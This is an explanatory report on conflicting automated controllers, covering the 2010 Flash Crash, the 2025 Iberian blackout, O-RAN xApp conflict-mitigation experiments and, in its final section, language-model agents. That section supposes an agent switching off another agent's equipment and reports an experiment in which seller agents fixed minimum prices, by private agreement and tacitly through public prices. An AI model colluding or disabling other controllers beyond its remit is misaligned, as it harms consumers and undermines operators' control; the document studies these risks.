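Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. They released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

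Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

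*When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) describes other programs, which had different objectives. Market makers buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy, which usually steadies prices. Arbitrage programs keep the prices of related products aligned. Momentum traders buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, which can speed up a fall. Many of these programs belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that trade within fractions of a second and try to hold few assets at any time.

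| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The investment firm's program began to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds |
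| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price stabilised |
| 2:51 | The investment firm's program finished |

In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. Such a gap between activity and net effect can be a warning sign.

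High-frequency trading also made the selling program sell faster, because the program treated volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9 percent of that volume sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass another 10,000 back and forth, the program sells 1,800, although no new buyer wants to keep any. In the terms used for mobile networks, this was an indirect conflict, because each program sent its own orders but all of them moved the same price.

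The disruption then spread to individual shares. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, explains that arbitrage traders carried it to other markets within minutes. Most participants' programs stopped trading automatically when the sudden price change breached their risk limits, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). Some firms also withdrew because they doubted their price data. Stopping protected each firm from losses but left fewer buyers in the market.

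The only bids left for some sell orders were therefore "stub quotes", placeholders far from any realistic price, such as one cent. The regulators counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60 percent away from those moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost nearly 1,000 points and ended the day down 348.

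### The dispute about causes

The regulators' own figures show that the large sale at the start of their account cannot alone explain the fall in price. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while the price was rising. The program therefore sold faster during the recovery than during the fall, and the price rose anyway because buyers had returned.

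In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined individual E-mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This suggests that these traders did not start the crash, though a pattern that is harmless on a normal day can still make a crash worse.

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) surveys several rival explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that market makers were increasingly trading against better-informed traders before the crash, which gives market makers a reason to leave. Cespa and Foucault describe a self-reinforcing loop in which traders learn less from prices as trading dries up, and so trade even less. Biais, Foucault and Moinas argue that fast traders' advantage in processing information can itself put the whole market at risk.

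A simulation in *Rock around the Clock* (2014) produced crashes of at least 5 percent, followed by recovery within 30 minutes, only when high-frequency traders were present. This shows that such traders can cause a flash crash in a model market, but it cannot show whether they caused the 2010 flash crash.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to this practice, known as spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. The explanations are partly compatible, since a large sale, false orders and departing buyers would all push the price down.

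### Price limits and checks on orders

The five-second pause gave buyers time to return. It applied to everyone in the E-mini market at once, whereas each firm that stopped trading on its own left the others with fewer trading partners. The pause did not cover individual shares, and many of the share trades at absurd prices happened after it.

US exchanges soon introduced pauses for individual shares. Since 2013, a mechanism called Limit Up-Limit Down has blocked trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies the band is normally 5 percent either way, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If trading in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, all exchanges pause it for five minutes.

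A separate rule pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The earlier rule required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash, a fall of about 9 percent, did not trigger it.

The SEC also banned stub quotes and adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, and to reject those that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. These checks would probably not have stopped the large sale of 6 May, because the firm could afford it and each order looked ordinary.

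The evidence on these safeguards is mixed. In August 2012, when the Market Access Rule was already in force, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's checks were inadequate, so the loss points more to Knight's failure to follow the rule than to a flaw in the rule.

On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. The pauses interrupted sharp falls, but they also made it harder to price funds that held paused shares. In March 2020 the whole market paused on four days and reopened in an orderly way each time. Nobody can know how much worse prices would have been on those days without the pauses.

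### Voltage, reactive power and oscillation

Supply on a power grid has to match demand at every moment, so the grid cannot be paused the way trading can. Staff must also keep the voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, within a set range.

In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between power plants and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*, a lecture for non-specialists, that producing reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current it carries, so a lightly loaded line raises the voltage.

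Suppose two identical lines each produce 100 Mvar and, at their present current, absorb 100 Mvar. Staff then connect a third identical line. The same total current now divides among three lines, so each carries two-thirds as much and absorbs 100 × (2/3)² ≈ 44 Mvar. Together the lines produce 300 Mvar and absorb 133 Mvar, and the surplus of 167 Mvar raises the voltage.

Large generators can also swing against one another as if connected by springs, sending power back and forth between regions. Damping measures how quickly these swings die away. At 4 percent damping, each swing is about 22 percent smaller than the one before, and at 6 percent it is about 31 percent smaller. At zero damping the swings continue indefinitely, and at negative damping they grow.

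*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how a growing power oscillation brought down a grid in western North America on 10 August 1996. After several lines had failed, the oscillation between Oregon and California grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds. Several grid operators in the region now connect extra lines when a dangerous oscillation appears.

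### The half hour before the Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate the Iberian blackout. The panel's leaders came from two unaffected grid operators. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

Two oscillations preceded the blackout. The first began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes, with a swing every 1.6 seconds. Bialek attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes, with a swing every five seconds between Iberia and eastern Europe.

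Control-room staff in Spain and France responded with several measures:

- They reconnected ten or eleven lines (the sources differ) to strengthen the grid.
- They reduced the flow of power from Spain to France.
- They set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power.
- They disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations.

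Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says it was following a procedure agreed with its French counterpart. The measures worked, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping rose from near zero to about 6 percent in the first oscillation and about 4 percent in the second.

The measures also raised the voltage. The extra lines produced reactive power, the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed it, and the smaller exports left lines more lightly loaded. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the increase as a natural result of the measures and notes that the voltage was still within its permitted range.

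An operator that knew which lines mattered most for damping might sometimes be able to reconnect fewer of them and get the damping with less of the side effect. In a model of the western North American grid, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues disconnected three parallel lines one at a time. Losing either of two lines cut damping from 4.79 percent to about 2 percent, but losing the third cut it to −4.08 percent. The study did not test this approach for Spain.

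### How protective disconnections spread the failure

The voltage in Spain began to rise quickly at around 12:32. Many wind and solar plants did not counteract the rise because Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps a plant's reactive power in constant proportion to its output regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, large renewable plants absorbed about 100 Mvar less when their output fell by about 500 MW within 48 seconds, at a time when the grid needed them to absorb more.

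Conventional plants were supposed to help control the voltage, but the panel found that some did not meet the requirements. Those requirements did not specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and a plant that did not meet them faced no financial penalty.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, with the loss of 727 MW |
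| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems began cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped exporting power |

Overvoltage protection disconnected the Granada transformer. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid at that point was 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Albustami and Taha explain that a plant's protection generally measures the voltage on the plant's own side of the connection, which can be too high while the grid voltage is normal.

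The transformer had also been absorbing 165 Mvar. Once it disconnected, the voltage rose further and brought other plants closer to their limits. To illustrate how this spreads with invented numbers, suppose the voltage is 430 kV and three plants each hold it down by 3 kV. Their protection disconnects them at 431, 433 and 436 kV.

| Step | Voltage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A small disturbance adds 1 kV | 431 kV | The first plant disconnects |
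| Its 3 kV of support is lost | 434 kV | The second plant disconnects |
| Another 3 kV is lost | 437 kV | The third plant disconnects |
| Another 3 kV is lost | 440 kV | No support is left |

A disturbance of 1 kV has raised the voltage by 10 kV. If the first plant's protection had been set at 435 kV instead of 431 kV, none of the plants would have disconnected. Each setting protects the equipment behind it, but only someone who examines all three together can see that one disconnection can trigger the next.

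The grid's last-resort protection then made the overvoltage worse. When many plants disconnect, supply falls below demand and the grid's frequency drops. Automatic systems respond by cutting off some customers, which normally restores the balance. But customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, and supplying that equipment loads the lines, both of which hold the voltage down. Bialek explains that cutting customers off therefore raised the voltage again and caused more plants to disconnect. The protection reduced demand to restore the frequency when more demand would have helped lower the voltage.

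The blackout affected about 55 million people. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### What the panel established and what remains inference

The panel concluded that the blackout had no single root cause. According to Power Magazine, no factor alone would have caused the collapse, and the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented it. The panel also found that the damping measures raised the voltage and that each loss of reactive absorption raised it further.

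*Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, notes that the factual report gave no reason for the Badajoz disconnections. pv magazine reports that in its final report, the panel still could not explain some disconnections because data were missing.

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the companies involved disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2026) says the final report shows that the company's conduct could not have caused the blackout. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for a separate technical review, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Bialek reports that the Spanish regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

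Two of these findings support well the inference that the controllers had conflicting objectives. First, staff used the same lines and reactors to control both oscillations and voltage, and the settings that helped with one made the other worse. Second, plants disconnected to protect their own equipment when the grid needed them to stay connected. Bialek comes close to this reading when he names "overlooked interactions" between oscillations and voltage control as a direct cause.

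But the blackout was only partly a case of conflict, which would do harm even if every part worked as specified. The panel found protection settings that did not meet the requirements, as well as the generators that gave too little voltage support. It is also uncertain how much the damping measures mattered. An engineering professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considers the exact role of the oscillations unclear. Leaving them undamped would also have been risky.

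Neither event required learned or AI control. The panel's summary lists no such control among the causes of the blackout, which involved fixed power factors, fixed protection thresholds and manual switches. The program behind the large sale in 2010 followed a fixed percentage. High-frequency traders rarely disclose how their programs work, and some of these programs may have included learned components, but the published explanations of the crash do not depend on them.

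### The time available for human action

| | Flash Crash | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Slower phase | 9 minutes from the start of the sale to the steep fall | About 10 minutes from the end of the second oscillation to the rapid voltage rise |
| Fast phase | About 4.5 minutes from the steep fall to the pause | 24 seconds from the Granada disconnection to the loss of the alternating-current lines |
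| What stopped it | An automatic five-second pause | Nothing |

During the sale, someone at the investment firm could have stopped the program or given it a price limit. In the final 14 seconds before the pause, a person could hardly have understood what was happening, let alone fixed it.

In Spain, staff could have used the ten minutes after the second oscillation to connect more reactors. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the country's reactor capacity was connected. But the voltage was still within its limits, so staff had no clear reason to hurry. Once the voltage rose quickly, there was no time left, because they had to decide on each reactor and switch it by hand. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that responds automatically to voltage could have helped. Heise online's *Blackout on the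 Iberian Peninsula* lists a lack of automation among the causes.

According to pv magazine, the panel recommends that plants control voltage actively instead of running at a fixed power factor, and that Europe adopt a common operating range of 380 to 420 kV. This would lower Spain's upper limit by 15 kV, leaving that much more room before plants disconnect, if their protection settings don't change.

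## Learning controllers in mobile networks, 2020 to 2026

Open mobile networks can keep better records than the investigators of the Iberian blackout had. In a network that follows the O-RAN (open radio access network) specifications, applications from different suppliers adjust the same base stations for different objectives, and one platform can log all their commands. Researchers can also run such a network with and without arbitration, which nobody would try on a national grid. Most of the experiments so far are simulations, and the researchers usually wrote the competing applications themselves. The experiments still measure conflict between controllers more directly than an accident report can.

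### The platform and its applications

A mobile network divides an area into cells, each with a base station that communicates with the phones inside it. When a phone moves into another cell, the network hands its connection over to that cell's base station. A single supplier used to provide the whole system and resolve conflicts within it, as Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) explain in *QACM*. O-RAN standardises the interfaces between the parts so that an operator can combine products from several suppliers, but then no single supplier knows how all the functions work together.

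O-RAN has two platforms for control applications. The faster one hosts "xApps", which act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The slower one hosts "rApps", which take longer than a second. It also passes policies and forecasts to the faster platform. One xApp might balance traffic between cells while another saves energy and a third prevents dropped calls. Each is a controller that acts by changing network settings, such as the transmit power of a cell.

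Many xApps contain trained models. The O-RAN specifications require every model to be trained and validated offline before deployment, according to *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh, 2025). As with telephone features, an xApp can pass validation on its own and still conflict with others on the live network.

### How the platform detects a conflict

Early versions of the O-RAN specifications defined direct, indirect and implicit conflicts but left detection methods to future study. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, proposed a program that intercepts every command before it reaches the network and can pass it on, change it or block it.

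To find direct conflicts, the program records the source, time, target, settings and intended duration of each command. It compares every new command with those still in effect and reports a conflict if it shares a target, such as a cell or a phone, and at least one setting with any of them. Without this check, the later command replaces the earlier one, and the first application may incorrectly estimate the effect of its command.

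To detect indirect conflicts, the program needs to know which groups of settings affect the same part of the network's operation. For example, antenna tilt and a setting called the cell individual offset both move the boundary where phones change cells. If two applications change settings in the same group, the program can report a possible conflict before either change takes effect. The operator can write these groups by hand, a standard can define them, or the program can learn them from performance data.

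The program searches for implicit conflicts only after a monitor detects a decline in performance, such as a rise in lost connections. It then looks up which settings changed shortly before, adds one to a counter for each command that may have caused the decline, and reports a conflict once a counter passes a threshold. If the threshold is five and the conflict disrupts service once an hour, users will have poor service for more than five hours before anyone learns of the conflict. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but produce more false reports, because an application that changes settings every minute will nearly always have changed one shortly before a decline.

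Some later systems, including the one in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, look for any kind of conflict only after performance declines. Wadud and colleagues use simple rules to classify the conflict. If an application other than the affected one made the latest change, the program checks whether the two share that setting, then whether the setting belongs to the group known to influence the measure that declined. It classifies everything else as implicit. The rules took 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds per conflict and made no mistakes, but the test used a model with five invented applications. On a real network, a crowd leaving a stadium could also cause a decline, and the rules would then wrongly attribute it to an application that had changed a setting just before.

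A platform's log also covers only its own applications, so if two neighbouring platforms hand the same phone back and forth between their cells, neither log would show why. Adamczyk and Kliks therefore propose that neighbouring platforms exchange their current commands through the slower platform.

### An energy-saving application against a mobility application

A mobility application is meant to keep connections stable as people move between cells. An energy-saving application reduces a cell's transmit power when few people are using it. Both can set the same cell's power. Wadud and colleagues simulated this pair with four base stations and a hundred users.

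Engineers state transmit power in dBm, a scale on which an increase of 10 means ten times the power, so 20 dBm is 0.1 watts and 30 dBm is 1 watt. In the model that Cinemre and colleagues use, signal loss grows by 37.6 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance. Cutting the power by 10 decibels therefore shrinks a cell's range to 10<sup>−10/37.6</sup> ≈ 0.54 of its original value.

Suppose two base stations are 900 metres apart and each has a range of 500 metres at 30 dBm. Their cells overlap by 100 metres, so a car travelling at 15 m/s has 6.7 seconds to change cells. At night the energy-saving application lowers one cell's power to 20 dBm, which reduces its range to 271 metres. The car now takes 8.6 seconds to cross a gap of 129 metres between the cells, and its call drops. The mobility application responds to dropped calls by raising the power again, but the cell still has little traffic,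 so the energy-saving application lowers the power once more.

The kind of conflict depends on how the mobility application responds and on what the engineers have listed.

| Response of the mobility application | Kind of conflict | When the platform can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| It raises the power of the same cell | Direct | Before the command takes effect |
| It changes a handover setting, and the engineers have listed power as affecting handovers | Indirect | Before the command takes effect |
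| It changes a handover setting, but power is missing from the list | Implicit | After calls have dropped |

A fixed priority would either drop calls or save no energy. But if a handover needs only 3 seconds, an overlap of 45 metres is enough. The cell could then run at about 28.1 dBm, cutting its transmitted power by about 35 percent without dropping the call.

### Experiments with fixed priority

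Adamczyk and Kliks began with fixed priority because it is simple and works with any application. They simulated a city network with 19 base stations and 380 moving users. A mobility application adjusted handover settings, while a load-balancing application shifted phones from crowded cells to quieter ones. The two conflicted indirectly because both moved the boundaries between cells. The baseline was the same network without conflict mitigation.

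In a simulation, giving priority to the mobility application reduced handovers by more than 7 percent but increased blocked calls, because the load-balancing application could no longer relieve crowded cells. When the load-balancing application had priority, blocked calls fell by more than 7 percent, but handovers and lost connections increased. The simulation did not test the detection of implicit conflicts.

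*Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives full counts for a smaller simulated network over 200 seconds. In a "ping-pong" handover, a phone changes cells and soon changes back.

| | No mitigation | Priority for load balancing | Priority for mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction with data speed | 63.27% | 63.02% | 65.50% |
| Blocked calls | 547 | 508 | 542 |
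| Lost connections | 204 | 217 | 204 |
| Handovers | 5,630 | 5,701 | 5,415 |
| Ping-pong handovers | 3,371 | 3,476 | 3,273 |

The paper gives one total for each case, with no range. If blocked calls occurred independently, chance would typically move a total of 547 up or down by about 23. The drop to 542 could easily be random variation, and even the drop to 508 is weak evidence. Giving load balancing priority slightly lowered satisfaction here but raised it by 0.7 percent in the larger network, so an operator could not safely copy a priority rule from one network to another.

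Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested the framework with real radio transmission. They used one base station and three phones, and divided the network's capacity into a priority share and an ordinary share. Every 10 seconds, two applications each set the size of these shares. One always split the capacity equally. The other gave the priority group

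(fraction of phones in the group + 1/2) / 2

With one phone in each group, both applications choose 50 percent. When another phone joins the priority group, the formula gives (2/3 + 1/2) / 2 ≈ 58 percent, while the equal split stays at 50. A test with only two phones would have missed this conflict, which appears as soon as a third connects.

The researchers ran the experiment ten times with the framework and ten times without. With the framework, the average standard deviation of download speed fell 78 percent, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second. Even the least stable run with the framework (1.51) was steadier than the most stable run without it (2.18), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Average speed also rose 6 percent, but the speeds in individual runs with and without the framework overlap widely. In one run without the framework, a phone's speed varied by more than a factor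 of two, although the two commands differed by only about 8 percentage points. The repeated switching itself may have disturbed the connection.

The framework achieved this stability by rejecting the equal-split application's conflicting commands. The operator could have achieved much the same result by switching that application off. The experiment is good evidence that the platform can detect a direct conflict on real equipment, but it does not show whether arbitration can serve both objectives.

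### Searching for a compromise

QACM, short for QoS-aware conflict mitigation, looks for a compromise instead. QoS means quality of service, and each application has a target for it. For every possible value of the disputed setting, the applications predict their own performance. QACM converts these predictions to a common scale and chooses the value with the lowest cost:

cost = 1000 × (w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …) − s²

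Here d<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which application *i* misses its target, w<sub>i</sub> is its weight and s is the number of applications that meet their targets. The weights add up to 1.

Wadud and colleagues simulated two base stations and ten users. A coverage application had set the transmit power to 40 dBm, and an energy-saving application then cut it to 6 dBm. The baseline method, which maximises the product of the applications' benefits, kept 6 dBm and left data throughput 39 percent below target. QACM chose 15 dBm, which met the energy target exactly and reduced the throughput shortfall to 3 percent. Wadud and colleagues also report that the baseline's power consumption was 142 percent below its limit, which is physically impossible, so the percentages probably refer to normalised scores.

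QACM's stated aim is to satisfy as many applications as possible, but its formula gives more weight to the total shortfall than to the number of targets met. With three equally weighted applications, missing one target by a full unit on the common scale adds 333 to the score that QACM minimizes, while meeting all three targets subtracts only 9. A large shortfall for one application can still produce the lowest score if it avoids shortfalls for the others.

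Resolving one conflict can also create another. In a numerical model with five invented applications, QACM met the targets of two applications by setting a disputed value to about 27, which pushed a third below its target. When QACM recalculated with equal weights for all three, the value stayed the same. QACM lowered it to about 18 only when the third application received 70 percent of the weight, and one of the original two then missed its target.

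The simulation did not include an actual controller platform. It used simplified neural networks to predict each application's performance from the settings alone. Wadud and colleagues acknowledge that performance in a real network also depends on the network's changing state. A wrong prediction would lead QACM to choose the wrong compromise.

### Choosing which applications run

Cinemre and colleagues leave the applications unchanged and control when they run. In their simulation with four radio units and 16 users, one learning application sets the transmit power for each block of radio spectrum, and another assigns the blocks to users. Both have the same objective, to transmit as much data as possible. Each trained alone over 100,000 simulated episodes, while the simulator divided the other application's resource equally.

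The two applications still harmed each other's results when they ran without coordination. For example, the power application could assign power to a block that no user had received. Performance dropped by 5 percent with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16 percent with heavy traffic and fast-moving users.

The researchers then trained a scheduler that uses the average user speed and the amount of traffic to choose which applications are active. At first it could choose only between the two trained applications. This worked better than running both without coordination, but worse than running one of them alone. Performance was best when the scheduler could also use two simple applications that divide power or spectrum equally, probably because pairing a trained application with a simple one recreates the conditions in which the trained one learned.

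The scheduler also has to be trained, and its only objective in this experiment was the total amount of data transmitted. The experiment does not show how the scheduler would choose between applications with incompatible objectives, such as saving energy and keeping calls connected.

### Newer methods since 2025

The results from 2023 and 2024 now serve mainly as baselines. Cinemre and colleagues report that the O-RAN Alliance has published a separate specification for conflict mitigation, covering detection, resolution and avoidance. The specification fills much of the gap that motivated Adamczyk and Kliks's work.

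Other researchers try to find conflicts before deployment. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, a system that runs applications in a test environment and measures how strongly their effects differ. An operator can then avoid deploying a bad combination, but PACIFISTA does not choose between individual commands during operation. The paper also describes a method that uses graph learning to find hidden links between applications, and another that uses causal inference to estimate which setting affected performance. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* starts from a conflict that has already been detected, and tests its method on a coverage application and an energy-saving application.

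The evidence on implicit conflicts is still thin. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists two earlier experiments on physical test networks, one with a single phone and the other with three, that covered only direct conflicts. It also lists a simulation that used AI to detect all three kinds of conflict among 5 to 50 synthetic applications.

### Why learning makes conflicts harder to manage

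The two models in the scheduler experiment stayed fixed after training. If applications instead keep learning during operation, each one changes the conditions in which the others learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and Belter and Głąbowski cite a survey that describes it as a fundamental problem in multi-agent learning.

Suppose a cut in transmit power would cause six dropped calls an hour, but a mobility application prevents four of them by handing phones over early. The energy-saving application learns that the cut causes two dropped calls an hour, which is within its limit of three. The mobility application then learns to hand phones over later to avoid ping-pong handovers. It now prevents only one of the six dropped calls, so the same power cut causes five. The energy-saving application will keep making the cut until it has collected enough new data, and by then the mobility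 application may have changed again.

This also limits how long a test result remains useful. If an operator runs ten applications and each receives one update a month, the combination changes every three days on average. Belter and Głąbowski add that mathematical results for a single learner, including those on whether learning converges, do not simply carry over to several learners.

Applications can also learn together. Adamczyk and Kliks describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which two cooperating applications achieved higher throughput and lost fewer data packets than two that learned separately. But suppliers must design their products for joint learning, which becomes harder with every additional application. Freezing the models after validation prevents them from adapting to each other, but also from adjusting when traffic patterns change.

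### Rechecking the assumptions behind a decision

Belter and Głąbowski propose treating every approval of a command as temporary. A separate layer between the applications and the network would store each decision as an action *a*, a set of assumptions α and a set of dependencies δ, such as the resources and other controllers that it relies on. At time *t* the decision is valid only if

State(t) ⊨ α and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

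That is, the current state of the network must satisfy the assumptions, and the dependencies must have stayed within acceptable limits.

In one example, an energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, one of the frequency bands that a cell uses. The decision rests on three assumptions: traffic will stay low, the remaining capacity will be sufficient, and no other controller needs the carrier. The layer approves the decision, but then a capacity controller forecasts more traffic. When the layer checks again, the assumptions no longer hold, so it replaces the command with one that reduces the carrier's power. It could also delay or reject the command, or reverse it if the carrier were already off. The air traffic controller's instruction at Überlingen needed this kind of recheck once TCAS had told the other crew to descend.

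A neural network cannot simply list its assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski would collect them from other sources:

- the operator's rules and limits
- the state of the network when the model made the decision
- estimates of which inputs influenced the model most
- records of when similar decisions turned out well or badly

If this information is incomplete, the layer would initially accept a decision only while its recorded conditions stay the same. In a busy network some condition is always changing, so this rule could block many harmless commands. Engineers would have to decide which changes matter and how large a change to allow. The recheck would also miss any link that nobody has recorded.

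The checks also have to fit within the control cycle. If a cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, and making a decision takes 60 and carrying it out takes 25, 15 remain for checks. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs, so checking them all at 0.1 milliseconds per pair would take 19 milliseconds. The proposal saves time by checking only controllers with related dependencies before execution and leaving deeper analysis for later.

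If time runs out, the layer rejects the lower-priority command and lets the other proceed. The idea draws on the Simplex architecture, which falls back on a controller that engineers have proved safe. Here, however, nobody has proved that the higher-priority command is safe. Belter and Głąbowski also leave open what should happen when two controllers are equally critical.

Belter and Głąbowski present an architecture and an illustrative case, but the proposal has not yet been tested experimentally. They say that experiments must establish how long the checks take and how well they scale. The proposal describes precisely what the layer would need to do, but there is no evidence yet that such a layer would reduce conflicts.

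### From dropped calls to injuries

The finding that a conflict can do more harm under heavy load probably applies beyond mobile networks, because it does not depend on anything specific to radio. The percentages are less likely to apply elsewhere, because they depend on the simulated traffic, the chosen applications and the baseline.

Mobile networks also tolerate failures that a safety-critical system could not. QACM's example targets include a minimum handover success rate of 99 percent for communication between vehicles and their surroundings. A car that changed cells once a minute could meet this target and still have a failed handover every 100 minutes on average. That may be acceptable for a map update, but not if the car needs the connection to brake.

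None of these experiments was designed to measure rare, severe failures. The ten runs on the physical test network are enough to show a large change in stability, but even ten successful runs in a row would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent per run. They would provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million hours.

Arbitration methods would also need to change. QACM can accept a shortfall in one objective to improve others. In a system that can injure people, engineers would have to exclude every setting that breaks a safety limit before looking for a compromise among the rest. Reversing a command is also less useful there, because an operator can switch a carrier back on but cannot undo an injury.

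Detecting conflicts before commands are executed carries over best. In the crew module, a search for direct conflicts would find nothing, because the heater and the cooler are separate actuators. A list of settings that affect the cabin temperature would reveal the indirect conflict at the first pair of commands. A monitor that waited for the temperature to leave its permitted range could report the conflict too late.

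## Language-model agents given incompatible instructions, 2025 and 2026

The applications in a mobile network can do harm only through the settings the platform lets them change. But a language-model agent that can write and run programs can change nearly anything on the computers it has access to, including other agents' programs and access rights.

In the simplest test for conflict, Wadud and colleagues treat a direct conflict as possible when two controllers can command the same setting. Two agents with full control of one server can both command every setting on it, so the test would flag every such pair and the operator would learn nothing from it.

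Agents can also plan and communicate. In the crew module, a heater controller that cannot reach 21 °C only raises its output. An agent with the same target could look for the reason, find the cooler and switch it off. It could also message the agent running the cooler and agree on a common target. A conflict between agents can therefore be much worse than one between thermostats, or end much sooner.

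### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Objectives | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | The agents want the same result but choose actions that do not fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but partly compatible | The agents miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none |
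| Collusion | Competing | The agents cooperate where people want them to compete |

Suppose two agents each need 6 kW for an hour from a supply that trips above 10 kW. If both switch on at once, the supply trips and neither finishes. This counts as conflict because both could have finished within two hours by taking turns.

The terms direct, indirect and implicit describe where the effects of two controllers meet, whereas Hammond and colleagues' three categories describe why the controllers fail. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller and TCAS gave the Tupolev directly conflicting commands, but both commands were meant to keep the aircraft apart. Under Hammond and colleagues' scheme, that would be miscoordination.

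Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that chose driving actions from descriptions of traffic scenes. They trained one on the US convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, but they failed because they followed incompatible conventions, not because they lacked skill.

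Agents with the same objective can often avoid miscoordination by communicating. One announces what it will do, and the others can believe it and adjust their plans because none of them gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, except where agents have no time or means to communicate. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing an objective at the expense of others.

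Communication can even cause collusion. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a market in which three to eight agents sold the same product. All had the same costs, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public price list.

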